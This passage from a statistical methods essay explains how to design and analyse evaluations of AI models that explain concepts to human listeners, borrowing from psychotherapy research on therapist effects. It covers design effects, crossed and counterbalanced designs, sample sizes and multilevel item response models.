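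Johns and colleagues suspect that the statistical model underestimated this effect, because a study of a very similar service with a simpler model found 6 to 7 percent. But Ali and colleagues also ran a simpler model as a check and report no estimate above 1.3 percent. The difference between the estimates for the two services remains unexplained.

Therapists' results may differ less when treatment is short. Johns and colleagues report that in Saxon and colleagues' data, the therapist effect was 2 percent among patients who attended two sessions and 40 percent among those who attended 20. The number of sessions was not randomized, so the comparison may reflect which patients stay in therapy as well as the effect of the extra sessions. If length itself matters, a fifteen-minute conversation could miss differences between explainers that would appear over several weeks of use. Difficulty may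 matter too. Johns and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Saxon and Barkham, which found that the effect rose from 1 to 10 percent with the severity of patients' symptoms.

### Two analyses of one depression trial

In 2006, two teams published analyses of the same depression trial and disagreed about whether outcomes depended on the therapist. The trial, sponsored by the US National Institute of Mental Health, compared treatments including interpersonal therapy, delivered by nine therapists, and cognitive behavioural therapy, delivered by eight. *Therapist effects in psychotherapy* (Kim, Wampold and Bolt, 2006) attributed about 8 percent of the variance in outcomes to therapists and none to the choice between the two therapies. Irene Elkin, the trial's principal investigator, and her colleagues found no significant therapist effect.

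Ali and colleagues explain that the teams handled time differently. Kim, Wampold and Bolt used each patient's scores from before and after treatment, in a model with two levels, patients and their therapists. Elkin's team used scores from throughout treatment, which adds a third level for each patient's variation from session to session.

The extra level can shrink the percentage. Lutz, Leon and colleagues, in *Therapist Effects in Outpatient Psychotherapy*, analysed repeated scores from 1,198 patients of 60 therapists and divided the variance as follows:

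| Source of variance | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sessions of the same patient | 39.63 |
| Patients of the same therapist, in rate of improvement | 30.12 |
| Therapists, in rate of improvement | 6.28 |

The therapist effect is 8 percent of the total variation (6.28 / 76.04), or 17 percent if variation between sessions is left out (6.28 / 36.40). Lutz and colleagues report both figures and prefer the larger one, because it concerns how fast patients improve and excludes their ups and downs along the way. Evaluators of explainers face a similar choice. If they analyse single answers instead of each listener's total score, luck on individual questions adds to the denominator and makes the explainer effect look smaller.

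The choice of denominator cannot explain why one team saw a therapist effect and the other didn't, but their results were closer than their conclusions suggest. In their basic model, Kim, Wampold and Bolt estimated the effect on four outcome measures, both for patients who completed treatment and for everyone assigned to it. The eight estimates ranged from 1 to 10 percent, and only one was statistically significant. On a standard depression scale, the effect was 7 percent among patients who completed treatment and 1 percent among all patients.

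The trial had 17 therapists with about seven patients each, so by the usual formula its estimated therapist effect of 8 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The trial therefore can't rule out an effect of zero or one of 20 percent. Kim, Wampold and Bolt acknowledge the low power but still conclude that therapists matter more than treatments. Larger studies provide better evidence for a typical effect of about 5 percent, and Elkin's result is only weak evidence that therapists are interchangeable. An evaluation of 17 explainers with seven listeners each would be just as inconclusive.

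### The therapist-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Researchers long compared treatments as though it did not matter which therapists delivered them. In 1978, Colin Martindale called this mistake the "therapist-as-fixed-effect fallacy." He argued that a trial that ignores differences between therapists can, strictly speaking, support conclusions only about the therapists who took part. To generalize to other therapists, the analysis has to allow for the possibility that a different group might have produced a different result. Only one of the 33 studies he reviewed did this.

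Crits-Christoph and Mintz (1991), in *Implications of Therapist Effects for the Design and Analysis of Comparative Studies*, checked whether practice had improved. They found 140 comparisons of psychosocial treatments that one journal had published since 1980. In 26, a single therapist or pair delivered every treatment, or each treatment had only one therapist, so no analysis could separate therapist effects from treatment effects. Of the other 114, 77 ignored therapists completely, and only four handled them adequately. Some later papers mistakenly credit the 8.6 percent average to this article.

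Crits-Christoph and Mintz simulated trials of three equally good treatments, each delivered by different therapists, and counted how often an analysis that ignored therapists showed a difference between treatments at the 5 percent level. With eight patients per therapist and a therapist effect of 15 percent, this happened in 23 percent of trials. With 15 patients per therapist and an effect of 25 percent, it happened in 52 percent. Adding therapists did not appreciably change this error rate, because the analysis still understated the uncertainty by the same proportion.

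A short calculation explains these results. Let the total variance in outcomes be 1, the therapist effect ρ and the number of patients per therapist m. The average outcome of one therapist's patients then has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m = [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If the patients were independent of one another, the variance would be 1/m. The true variance is larger by a factor known as the *design effect*:

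design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 patients per therapist and a therapist effect of 5 percent, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Two hundred such patients provide about as much information as 103 independent ones, and the true standard error is √1.95, or 1.4, times the one calculated by ignoring therapists. In a comparison of two equally good treatments, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 16 percent. For the two simulated cases above, the same calculation gives error rates of 23 and 51 percent, almost exactly what Crits-Christoph and Mintz found.

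The formula also shows that a small therapist effect can matter a great deal when each therapist treats many patients. A 5 percent effect hardly matters with two patients per therapist, where the design effect is 1.05, but with 200 patients each, the design effect is almost 11. Evaluations of models tend to resemble the second case, with many listeners and few explainers.

Researchers in 32 of the 114 studies had first tested for differences between therapists, and nearly all of them used a 5 percent significance level or did not report the level. Crits-Christoph and Mintz object that such a test often misses real differences when samples are small. They recommend ignoring therapists only if the p-value is above about 0.2 or 0.3.

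Among the 33 most severely depressed patients in the depression trial, interpersonal therapy appeared to work better than cognitive behavioural therapy (p = 0.09), and the choice of therapy seemed to explain 6 percent of the variance. When Kim, Wampold and Bolt included therapists in the analysis, they estimated the therapist effect at 12 percent and the treatment effect at zero, although the therapist effect was far from statistically significant. They conclude that differences between therapists entirely explain the apparent advantage of interpersonal therapy. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 33 patients and 15 therapists. The p-value for the treatments rose from 0.09 to 0.22, so weak evidence became weaker. But a researcher who had dropped therapists from the analysis because their effect wasn't significant would have been left with a treatment effect of 6 percent instead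 of zero.

### When a fixed-effect analysis is defensible

In 2003, Siemer and Joormann began an exchange about whether fixed effects are always a mistake, as Martindale's term suggests. In a passage quoted by Wampold and Brown and by Kim, Wampold and Bolt, Siemer and Joormann say that whether to use fixed effects depends on which therapists the conclusions are meant to cover. If the conclusions cover only the therapists who took part, the analysis no longer has to allow for chance in which therapists were selected, so it can detect smaller differences between treatments.

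Serlin, Wampold and Levin replied in a comment subtitled "If it ain't broke, don't 'fix' it". As Kim, Wampold and Bolt present the reply, a random-effects analysis is still appropriate if researchers generalise only to therapists similar to those in the trial, despite critics' objection that trials almost never select their therapists at random. Conclusions that apply only to the few therapists in a trial are of little use to anyone else.

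The reply is persuasive for therapists, because a health service that reads about a trial will not be hiring those 17 people. For models, the right analysis depends more on the question. A company choosing between two released models may care only about those two, in which case fixed effects suit its question well. But a claim that quizzing listeners teaches them more than giving them examples is about a method, and should hold for models outside the study too. A fixed-effect analysis cannot support that claim, however precise its results look.

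"Similar" is also harder to define for models than for therapists, who share training and a profession. An evaluator who uses random effects should therefore say which models the conclusion is meant to cover, such as chat models of roughly the same capability.

### One model for each method

The trouble is greatest when each treatment has only one therapist. With m patients per therapist, the standard error of the difference between two treatments, in standard deviations of the outcome, is

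√(2 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m])

More patients shrink the second term inside the square brackets but leave the first one, ρ, untouched. For a therapist effect of 5 percent, the results are:

| Patients per therapist | Standard error for these two therapists only | Standard error for therapists in general |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.32 |

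However many patients take part, the standard error for therapists in general cannot fall below √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32, so a difference between the treatments would have to exceed 0.62 standard deviations to be significant at the 5 percent level.

The same arithmetic applies to explanation methods. Suppose a researcher tests explanation by examples on one model and explanation by quiz on another, with 200 listeners each. Scores on the refusal test have a standard deviation of 3, and the quiz group averages 1.2 more correct answers, a lead of 0.4 standard deviations. An analysis that ignores differences between the models gives a standard error of 0.10, so the lead is four standard errors and looks conclusive. If models differ as much as therapists do, the correct standard error for a claim about the methods is 0.33, and the lead is only 1.2 standard errors. Even if the methods were equally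 good, more than a fifth of such studies would show a gap at least that large.

The researcher could not discover this from the data, because with one model per method, the results don't show how much models using the same method would differ. The researcher has to take a value for ρ from elsewhere, and five percent is only a guess for models. The memory experiments mentioned earlier found much larger shares, though for the models' own behaviour and not for what people learned from them. If ρ were 20 percent, the standard error could not fall below 0.63. But two versions of the same model might differ much less than two therapists do.

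Running both methods on the same model removes that model's general skill from the comparison. But a method may still suit one model better than another, just as some therapists may be better at one therapy than another. Crits-Christoph and Mintz estimated this mismatch in five trials whose therapists delivered more than one treatment. It accounted for less than 2 percent of the variance on average in four of the trials and 10.5 percent in the other. At 1.6 percent, the standard error could not fall below √(2 × 0.016), or 0.18. At 10.5 percent, the limit would be 0.46, which is higher than the limit for two separate therapists when therapists account for 5 percent of the variance. So using the same model for both methods usually helps, but a general claim about the methods still requires several models. The number needed depends on how consistently the methods perform across models.

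### Small shares of variance and large benefits

A 5 percent therapist effect describes how much therapists differ from one another and leaves out what they achieve in common, so it doesn't mean that therapy contributes 5 percent of a patient's recovery. In Saxon and colleagues' model, patients of an average therapist improved by 7.8 points, while the standard deviation between therapists was 1.5. If every therapist had been exactly average, the therapist effect would have been zero and patients would still have improved by 7.8 points. Some of them would have recovered without therapy, and without an untreated group, the study can't show how much of the improvement the therapists caused.

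Differences that make up a small share of the variance can still matter to patients. Ten of the 61 therapists in that study did significantly worse than average and eight did significantly better. Recovery rates averaged 25.6 percent in the worse group and 63.7 percent in the better one. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because Saxon and colleagues used the same patients to select the therapists and to measure their results. Average improvement differed by 5.7 points between the two groups. If the standard deviation between therapists is 1.5 points, the expected difference between the best and worst groups of roughly these sizes is about 4.6 points. Differences in caseload may explain some of the excess, since the recovery rates and average improvements are unadjusted.

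The benefit of treatment looks small when expressed as a share of variance. Kim, Wampold and Bolt cite an estimate that whether people receive any treatment accounts for about 13 percent of the variance in outcomes. If the treated and untreated groups are the same size, a difference of d standard deviations between their average outcomes accounts for d² / (d² + 4) of the variance. Thirteen percent therefore corresponds to a difference of 0.77 standard deviations, which means the average treated patient does better than about 78 percent of untreated people.

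Explainers could show the same pattern in a more extreme form. Imagine that listeners average 15.8, 16.0 and 16.2 correct answers with three different models, and that similar people who had no conversation average 12. With many listeners per model and a standard deviation of 3 among them, the explainer effect is 0.04 / 9.04, or 0.4 percent. Yet each model raised its listeners' scores by about four correct answers, or 1.3 standard deviations. An evaluator who compared only the three models could not detect this gain.

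## Assigning listeners to explainers, and how many of each

An evaluator who randomly assigns listeners to explainers can estimate the average difference between explainers without knowing anything about the listeners. Random assignment alone is not enough to find out which listeners benefit, or whether some listener-explainer pairs work unusually well together. The evaluator also has to choose how many listeners and concepts to include, and using too few concepts can cancel most of the benefit of having many listeners.

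### What random assignment settles

Imagine that four people could each take the refusal test after questioning explainer 1, forget everything, and take it again after questioning explainer 2. Their numbers of correct answers might be:

| Listener | After explainer 1 | After explainer 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 17 | 15 | +2 |
| Omar | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Priya | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| Ben | 9 | 11 | −2 |
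| Average | 13 | 12 | +1 |

Listeners in a real study can't forget what they have already heard, so suppose each person questions only one explainer and the evaluator sees only one of that person's two scores. Two of the four people, chosen at random, get explainer 1, and the others get explainer 2. If Dana and Priya get explainer 1, it leads by 15.5 to 11.5. If Omar and Ben do, it trails by 10.5 to 12.5. The six possible assignments give leads of 4, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −2, which average +1, the true difference. The evaluator doesn't need to measure how knowledgeable or curious anyone is. With only four people, a single assignment can be several points off, but the error shrinks as the groups grow.

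This works only if listeners keep to their assignment. If people pick their own explainer, or if one explainer's weaker listeners drop out before the test, the groups differ in more than the explainer.

Even a perfectly run comparison does not show which listeners benefit. The evaluator would see the same average lead if each of the four people gained one point from explainer 1. Comparing groups defined in advance, such as engineers and everyone else, helps a little, but it gives only an average for each group.

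The spread of scores doesn't determine how much the difference between explainers varies from listener to listener either. If scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ with the two explainers, the standard deviation of the individual differences can lie anywhere between |s₁ − s₂| and s₁ + s₂. For the two prompts that Fichtel and colleagues compared, with standard deviations of 15.6 and 16.6 points, it could be anywhere from 1 to about 32 points. The longer prompt could therefore have changed everyone's score by nearly the same amount, or helped some people enormously and set others back.

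Nor does random assignment of listeners show whether the result extends to other concepts.

### What four designs can identify

| Design | Example | What it identifies | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listener group | 100 people question explainer 1 | Average score, and average improvement if there is a pre-test | The explainer's contribution, the listeners' ability, practice and the ease of the concept |
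| Randomised nested | 50 people question explainer 1 and 50 others question explainer 2 | Average difference between the explainers | Listener effects, pairing effects and chance |
| Crossed | 100 people question both explainers once | Average difference and listener effects | Pairing effects and chance |
| Crossed with repeated conversations | 100 people question both explainers at least twice | Average difference, listener effects and pairing effects | Chance and the quirks of a pair with one particular concept |

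*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) works out which sources of variation each type of psychology experiment can separate, and the table follows its reasoning. In a crossed design, each listener is paired with every explainer, which removes listener effects from the comparison between explainers.

Judd and colleagues advise researchers to cross participants with conditions whenever they can, because this always gives a more sensitive test. They also warn that people who go through both conditions may become suspicious about the study's purpose. For example, someone who questions a plain explainer and then one that quizzes her may well guess which one the researchers favour.

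Medical researchers also need repetition to tell a pairing effect from chance. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, each patient takes all four standard first-line drugs for high blood pressure, one at a time, then repeats two of them. Without the repeats, a patient's lower blood pressure on one drug might mean that the drug suits that patient, or that something else changed, such as the weather. Such trials are rare because they are long and expensive, according to *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on personalised treatment in psychiatry and chronic pain. *Mastering variation* (2016) concludes that the common belief in a strong personal element in response to treatment has no sound statistical basis. Evaluators should be equally cautious about concluding that an explainer suits certain listeners if each listener talked to it only once.

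### Borrowing from research on pairs

The division into explainer, listener and pairing effects closely resembles the *social relations model*, which the psychologist David Kenny and his colleagues developed to study how people see and treat one another. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) gives the example of Alan, who thinks Debby is very intelligent. Alan may think most people are very intelligent (a perceiver effect), most people may think Debby is (a target effect), or Alan may rate Debby higher than those two tendencies predict (a relationship effect). Telling these effects apart requires each perceiver to rate several targets and several perceivers to rate each target. Separating the relationship effect from error requires at least two observations of each pair.

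In an evaluation of explainers, the listener is the perceiver and the explainer is the target. The suitable arrangement is a *block design*, in which every member of one group meets every member of another.

Relationship effects can be large. Judd and colleagues cite a study in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between the judges accounted for 15 percent of the variance, differences between the faces for 26 percent, particular judges' taste for particular faces for 33 percent, and error for the remaining 26 percent. Taste in faces is probably more personal than learning from an explanation, so relationship effects between explainers and listeners are probably smaller.

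Psychotherapy researchers can seldom use a block design, because a patient usually has one therapist. *Studying Psychotherapy Using the One-With-Many Design* (Marcus, Kashy and Baldwin, 2009) therefore adapted the model to data in which each therapist has many patients and each patient has one therapist. *A relational perspective on the association between working alliance and treatment outcome* (2018) applied this design to Swedish primary care, where patients and therapists rated their alliance (the quality of their collaboration) after the third session. Only 7.1 percent of the variance in patients' ratings was between therapists, and the rest was between patients of the same therapist.

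The study calls the larger share the "patient relationship effect", but says this share also includes measurement error and each patient's general tendency to rate high or low. Because each patient rated only one therapist, it is impossible to tell from these data how much of the 92.9 percent is due to the relationship.

A typical evaluation of explainers has the same structure, in which many listeners question each model but each listener questions only one. Evaluators can avoid this limitation more easily than clinics can, by asking listeners to question a second model.

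### Two listeners and two explainers

The smallest crossed design has two listeners and two explainers. Suppose listener A scores 80 percent with explainer 1 and 60 percent with explainer 2, while listener B scores 50 percent with both. The overall average is 60 percent.

Explainer 1 averages 65 and explainer 2 averages 55, so the explainer effects are +5 and −5. Listener A averages 70 and listener B averages 50, so the listener effects are +10 and −10. Adding these effects to the overall average gives a prediction for each pair, and the pairing term is what the prediction misses:

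| Pair | Prediction | Score | Pairing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with explainer 1 | 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 | 80 | +5 |
| A with explainer 2 | 60 + 10 − 5 = 65 | 60 | −5 |
| B with explainer 1 | 60 − 10 + 5 = 55 | 50 | −5 |
| B with explainer 2 | 60 − 10 − 5 = 45 | 50 | +5 |

Chance alone could make explainer 1 seem to suit listener A and explainer 2 seem to suit listener B. If the test has 20 questions and a listener has a 60 percent chance of answering each one correctly, the standard deviation of a score due to luck is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 points. The pairing term is (80 − 60 − 50 + 50) / 4, or 5 points. Because it combines four such scores and divides by four, its standard error is half that of a single score, or about 5.5 points, which is larger than the term itself.

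The explainer effect of 5 has the same standard error. Adding listeners would reduce that error, because chance averages out over more scores. It would not separate the effect of pairing from chance, because each new pair would also have a single score that contains both. An evaluator can estimate how much chance affects the test from the answers to individual questions. But chance also affects the conversation, such as when the model happens to pick a confusing example, and an evaluator cannot tell how often that happens from one conversation per pair.

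So both listeners question both explainers again, this time about a new concept. Here are two ways the second round might turn out:

| Second round | A with 1 | A with 2 | B with 1 | B with 2 | Explainer effect | Pairing term for A with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 76 | 62 | 50 | 52 | ±3 | +4 |
| Second possibility | 74 | 68 | 56 | 42 | ±5 | −2 |

If the pairing term is +5 the first time and +4 the second, that suggests a lasting match between listener A and explainer 1. If the second term is −2, that suggests the first result was chance, even though explainer 1's lead has held up. Two listeners are too few to support either conclusion, so a real study would look for consistency across many pairs.

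### Each conversation needs a new concept

A listener cannot unlearn a concept, so a score from a second conversation about it would reflect both explainers. This effect is called *carryover*. Researchers in a drug trial can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but *Response heterogeneity* expresses doubt that the effects of psychological therapies fade between treatments in the same way. Knowledge also persists, so each conversation in a crossed design needs its own concept.

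A new concept creates a new difficulty, since one concept may be easier than the other. Listeners may also do better the second time because they know what the test is like, or worse because they are tired. A *counterbalanced* schedule spreads these influences evenly over the explainers. For two explainers and two concepts, the evaluator divides the listeners at random into four groups of equal size:

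| Group | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explainer 1 on refusals | Explainer 2 on web searches |
| 2 | Explainer 2 on refusals | Explainer 1 on web searches |
| 3 | Explainer 1 on web searches | Explainer 2 on refusals |
| 4 | Explainer 2 on web searches | Explainer 1 on refusals |

Each explainer covers each concept equally often in first and second position. If refusals are three points easier than web searches, or everyone gains a point from practice, both explainers benefit equally, so the difference between their scores stays the same.

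Some studies cannot vary the order. In Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people always worked alone before they worked with a model, so the researchers checked for learning and fatigue using data from people who worked alone a second time.

When each listener talks with both explainers twice, each conversation covers a different one of four concepts, and the explainers appear in the order 1, 2, 2, 1 or 2, 1, 1, 2. Both explainers then have the same average position, so steady improvement with practice cancels out when they are compared within each listener. The concepts follow one of four orders, chosen so that each concept appears once in each position. Combining these with the two explainer orders gives eight groups, each with 12 of the 96 listeners.

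Counterbalancing cannot remove carryover that depends on which explainer came first. Suppose listeners score two points higher with explainer 2 because it teaches them to ask about borderline cases. The half who meet it first keep the habit and score one extra point with explainer 1. This raises explainer 1's average by half a point and shrinks explainer 2's measured lead from 2 points to 1.5. Such carryover is a real risk because, as Zhu and colleagues found, people settle early into a way of addressing a chatbot. An evaluator can check for it by comparing the explainers on first conversations only. That comparison is free of carryover, but it is as imprecise as any nested design.

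The concepts also have to be distinct. Learning that a model overreacts to the word "kill" would help a listener with both refusals in general and requests about computer programs, so those two concepts should not appear in the same schedule. Carryover can also mislead when the explainers run on different models, because a listener who has just found one model very cautious may expect the same of the next.

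Four conversations, each with a test, are a lot for a volunteer. A shorter alternative, known in medicine as the Balaam design, gives each person two conversations. Some listeners meet explainer 1 twice, some meet explainer 2 twice, and the rest meet both. *Submitted for Your Consideration*, a paper on clinical trial designs, argues that this design cannot separate individual response from other variability because nobody repeats every treatment. The objection holds for any single listener, but across the whole group, pairing effects should make a listener's two scores agree more closely when they come from the same explainer than when they come from different ones.

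Giving each listener only two conversations requires a much larger study. If the listener variance is 0.50, the pairing variance is 0.10 and the chance variance is 0.20 per conversation, the expected correlation between a listener's two scores is (0.50 + 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.75 for listeners who meet the same explainer twice and 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63 for those who meet two different explainers. With 140 listeners of each kind, or 560 conversations, the gap between these correlations is only about two standard errors. One hundred listeners with four conversations each would give a signal of about four standard errors from 400 conversations.

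### How precise a comparison is

The same three variances determine how precisely a study can compare two explainers. The chance variance is 2.0 / 10 = 0.20 because the score averages 10 test items, each with a noise variance of 2.0. A single score then has a variance of 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.80, or a standard deviation of 0.89. These values are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from a pilot study.

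In the nested design, with n listeners per explainer, all three sources add to the uncertainty:

standard error = √(2 × (listener + pairing + noise) / n)

With 50 listeners per explainer, this is √(2 × 0.80 / 50), or about 0.18. In the crossed design, N listeners meet both explainers, and the listener variance drops out:

standard error = √(2 × (pairing + noise) / N)

If 100 listeners each meet both explainers, the standard error is √(2 × 0.30 / 100), or about 0.08. Part of the gain comes from holding 200 conversations instead of 100. If 50 listeners each met both explainers, there would be as many conversations as in the nested study, and the standard error would be 0.11. A nested design would need about 267 listeners per explainer to reach 0.08.

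If two explainers differed by 0.45 standard deviations, as the good and weak therapists compared earlier did, the gap would be 0.40 on this scale. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the nested study would detect that gap only about 60 percent of the time, while the crossed study would detect it almost always.

Longer tests also help the crossed design more. Doubling the test to 20 items lowers the standard error from 0.077 to 0.063 in the crossed design, but only from 0.18 to 0.17 in the nested one. A longer test reduces noise, which causes most of the error in the crossed design, but not the differences between listeners, which cause most of it in the nested design.

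So far the calculation treats the concepts as the only ones of interest. If the conclusion should extend to other concepts, the evaluator has to allow for an explainer being better at some concepts than at others. Let this explainer-by-concept variance be 0.05, and let K be the number of concepts:

standard error = √(2 × (pairing + noise) / N + 2 × (explainer-by-concept) / K)

With 100 listeners and four concepts, this is √(0.006 + 0.025), or about 0.18. The variance of 0.05 is the smallest in the example, but because it is averaged over only four concepts, it cancels the crossed design's whole advantage over the original nested figure. The nested design's standard error also rises, to 0.24.

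All of these figures rest on some assumptions:

- The conclusion concerns these two explainers. Treating them as stand-ins for other models would repeat the fixed-effect fallacy.
- Listeners and concepts are random samples from the populations of interest, and listeners' results are independent of one another.
- The variances are the same for both explainers, and how well a listener matches one explainer is unrelated to how well she matches the other.
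- Each concept appears equally often with each explainer, and any carryover affects both explainers equally.
- Listeners do not differ in which concepts they find easy. If they do, the extra variation adds to the noise.

Judd and colleagues provide an online calculator for such designs, but it divides the variance slightly differently. A pairing variance of 0.10 corresponds to a participant-by-condition variance of 0.05, and the other 0.05 is added to the listener variance, which becomes 0.55. The explainer-by-concept variance needs to be split the same way.

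### How many concepts and how many explainers

Recruiting more listeners cannot compensate for a shortage of concepts. With the variances above, the crossed design has these standard errors:

| Listeners who meet both explainers | 4 concepts | 8 concepts | 16 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

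Thirty-two listeners and eight concepts are as informative as 100 listeners and four concepts. No listener has to learn all eight concepts, because the evaluator can give each listener two of them and give a second listener the same two with the explainers swapped, so that differences in difficulty between the concepts cancel out.

Judd and colleagues find that researchers commonly neglect the number of stimuli in a study. They cite a review of lie-detection experiments, which averaged 80 participants but only 12 people to be judged. Their rule of thumb is to enlarge the smaller sample first when participants and stimuli vary about equally. They also recommend giving participants different stimuli. If 30 people respond to 15 items each, giving everyone a different set raises the total from 15 items to 450. The results then generalise much better, with no extra work for participants. Writing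 450 sound test concepts would be impractical for most evaluators, but giving each of three groups of listeners a different set would triple the number of concepts tested.

The number of explainers matters when the claim is about a method, such as quizzing listeners. When a single model uses both methods, the standard error cannot fall below 0.18 or 0.46 standard deviations, depending on which therapy trial is used to estimate how much the difference between methods varies across models. With four models the limit drops to 0.09 or 0.23, and with sixteen to 0.04 or 0.11. Four models may be enough if that variation is as small as in most of the trials, but they are clearly too few if it is as large as in the remaining one.

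A study of five explainers can rank them, but estimating how much explainers differ in general takes many more. Even if an evaluator knew the true average of every explainer in the study, an estimate of the variance between explainers would have a relative standard error of about √(2 / (J − 1)), where J is the number of explainers. That error is 71 percent with five explainers, and reducing it to 20 percent would take 51.

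### Teaching chess concepts to four grandmasters

Sometimes the relevant listeners are too rare for a large sample. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach four of the world's best chess players ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts that fitted its games better than human games, and kept those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

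The players first solved puzzles that each called for one of the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

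All four improved, and together they went from 25 to 47 percent. The average gain over the 13 concepts was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, which is too small. Performance rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Any set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors, rather than the seven implied by 0.12.

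That calculation still treats the concepts as independent, although only four people learned them. If each player counts as one observation, the average gain is 23 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 45. The published improvement for the fourth player, 6 percentage points, is consistent with 7 correct answers out of 16 rather than 15. With that figure, the interval just includes zero, so the result's statistical significance depends on a single puzzle.

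The study belongs in the first row of the table of designs. AlphaZero was the only teacher, so the results cannot show whether it taught better than another chess program or a human coach. Each player also received different concepts, because the researchers wanted to try as many as possible. The first player's large gain may therefore reflect easier concepts or easier puzzles as much as a talent for learning from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations may simply have prompted players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced are less prone to this. The study had no comparison group for the grandmasters, but it did have one for the weaker versions of AlphaZero, and versions trained on examples of a concept learned it faster than those trained on random positions.

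Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and it is reasonable evidence for one because these players matched AlphaZero's choices more often after seeing its moves. The players could not ask AlphaZero questions, but Kim and colleagues suggest a conversational version in which a language model would infer what a player already understands and design puzzles to suit.

Four listeners could support a comparison of two such explainers if each had many conversations. Suppose each player learns 12 concepts, six from each explainer, and the evaluator swaps the explainers for half of the players. With the variances used above, the standard error for these four players would be √(2 × 0.20 / 24 + 2 × 0.05 / 12), or 0.16, which is below the 0.24 of the nested study with 100 listeners and four concepts. Generalizing to other players adds a pairing variance term of 2 × 0.10 / 4 under the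 square root, which raises the standard error to 0.27. When only a few dozen people in the world play at that level, the smaller standard error may be more relevant.

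## Estimating explainer, listener and pairing effects

The sample-size calculations above depend on the variances for listeners, pairs and concepts. Evaluators can estimate these variances, along with the difference between explainers, by fitting one statistical model to all the test answers together.

### A model for a single answer

Adding effects to percentages fails near the ends of the scale. If Dana already answers 95 percent of items correctly and a better explainer adds 10 points, the sum is 105 percent. Analysts therefore add the effects on another scale, the *log-odds*, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50 percent, 0.85 to 70 percent and 2.20 to 90 percent, and no sum of effects can push the probability below 0 or above 1. For one listener's answer to one item, such as one request on the refusal test, the model is

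log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + explainer + listener + pairing − concept difficulty − item difficulty

In the refusal example, listeners average 14 out of 20 across all models, or 70 percent, so the baseline is 0.85 in log-odds. Listeners to this model average 15, so its explainer effect is +0.25. Dana's average of 16 gives her a listener effect of +0.54, and Omar's 13 gives him −0.23. Without a pairing effect, Dana's log-odds on an average item are 0.85 + 0.25 + 0.54 = 1.64, which is an 84 percent chance. Omar's are 0.87, or a 70 percent chance. On a misleading request with a difficulty of 1.5, their chances fall to 53 and 35 percent.

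| Term | Usual treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Fixed for a few named models, random for a claim about models in general | A handful of models is too few to estimate how much models differ |
| Listener | Random | The claim is about people like these |
| Pairing | Random | The question is how much pairs vary, not how one pair did |
| Concept | Random if the claim covers other concepts, fixed if there are only two or three | With two or three, the claim covers only those concepts |
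| Item | Random | The items stand for other inputs of the same kind |

Most studies need two more terms. All the answers that follow one conversation share its luck, such as a confusing example, so each conversation needs a random effect of its own. An explainer may also be good at explaining refusals and poor at explaining web searches, so its effect has to vary from concept to concept. In the notation of brms, a free statistics package, the whole model is:

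```
correct ~ explainer + (1 | listener) + (1 | listener:explainer)
          + (1 | conversation) + (1 + explainer | concept) + (1 | item)
```

Each term in brackets is a random effect. The package estimates how easy an item is rather than how difficult, so the signs of the last two terms are reversed. If each model explains its own behaviour, the analyst should count the same request as a separate item for each model.

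Psychologists call this family of models *item response theory*. The simplest version, the Rasch model, sets the log-odds equal to a person's ability minus the item's difficulty. Bürkner (2019), in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan*, shows how to fit it as a multilevel model and how to extend it. One extension lets some items separate strong from weak listeners more sharply than others. Another adds a floor, g, for guessing:

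probability of a correct answer = g + (1 − g) × probability from the basic model

On a test with two choices, g is 0.5, and a score of 85 percent corresponds to 70 percent in the basic model. But a floor of g doesn't suit a test with misleading items, because listeners who rely on common sense can score below chance on them.

### Partial pooling

A listener who gets three out of three items right has a raw score of 100 percent and infinite log-odds, but she would probably get some later items wrong. *Partial pooling* moves each listener's estimate from her own score toward the average of all listeners, and moves it further when she has given fewer answers.

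Suppose that listeners average 70 percent correct and that their abilities have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. A listener with 17 out of 20 correct then gets an estimate of about 82 percent, and one with 3 out of 3 gets about 81 percent. The strength of pooling depends on the spread among listeners, which the analyst estimates from the same data rather than chooses.

The same method works for items. Bürkner argues that analysts can pool items without assuming the items are a random sample, because pooling makes the estimates less sensitive to noise. Pooling does not establish that a conclusion extends to other items.

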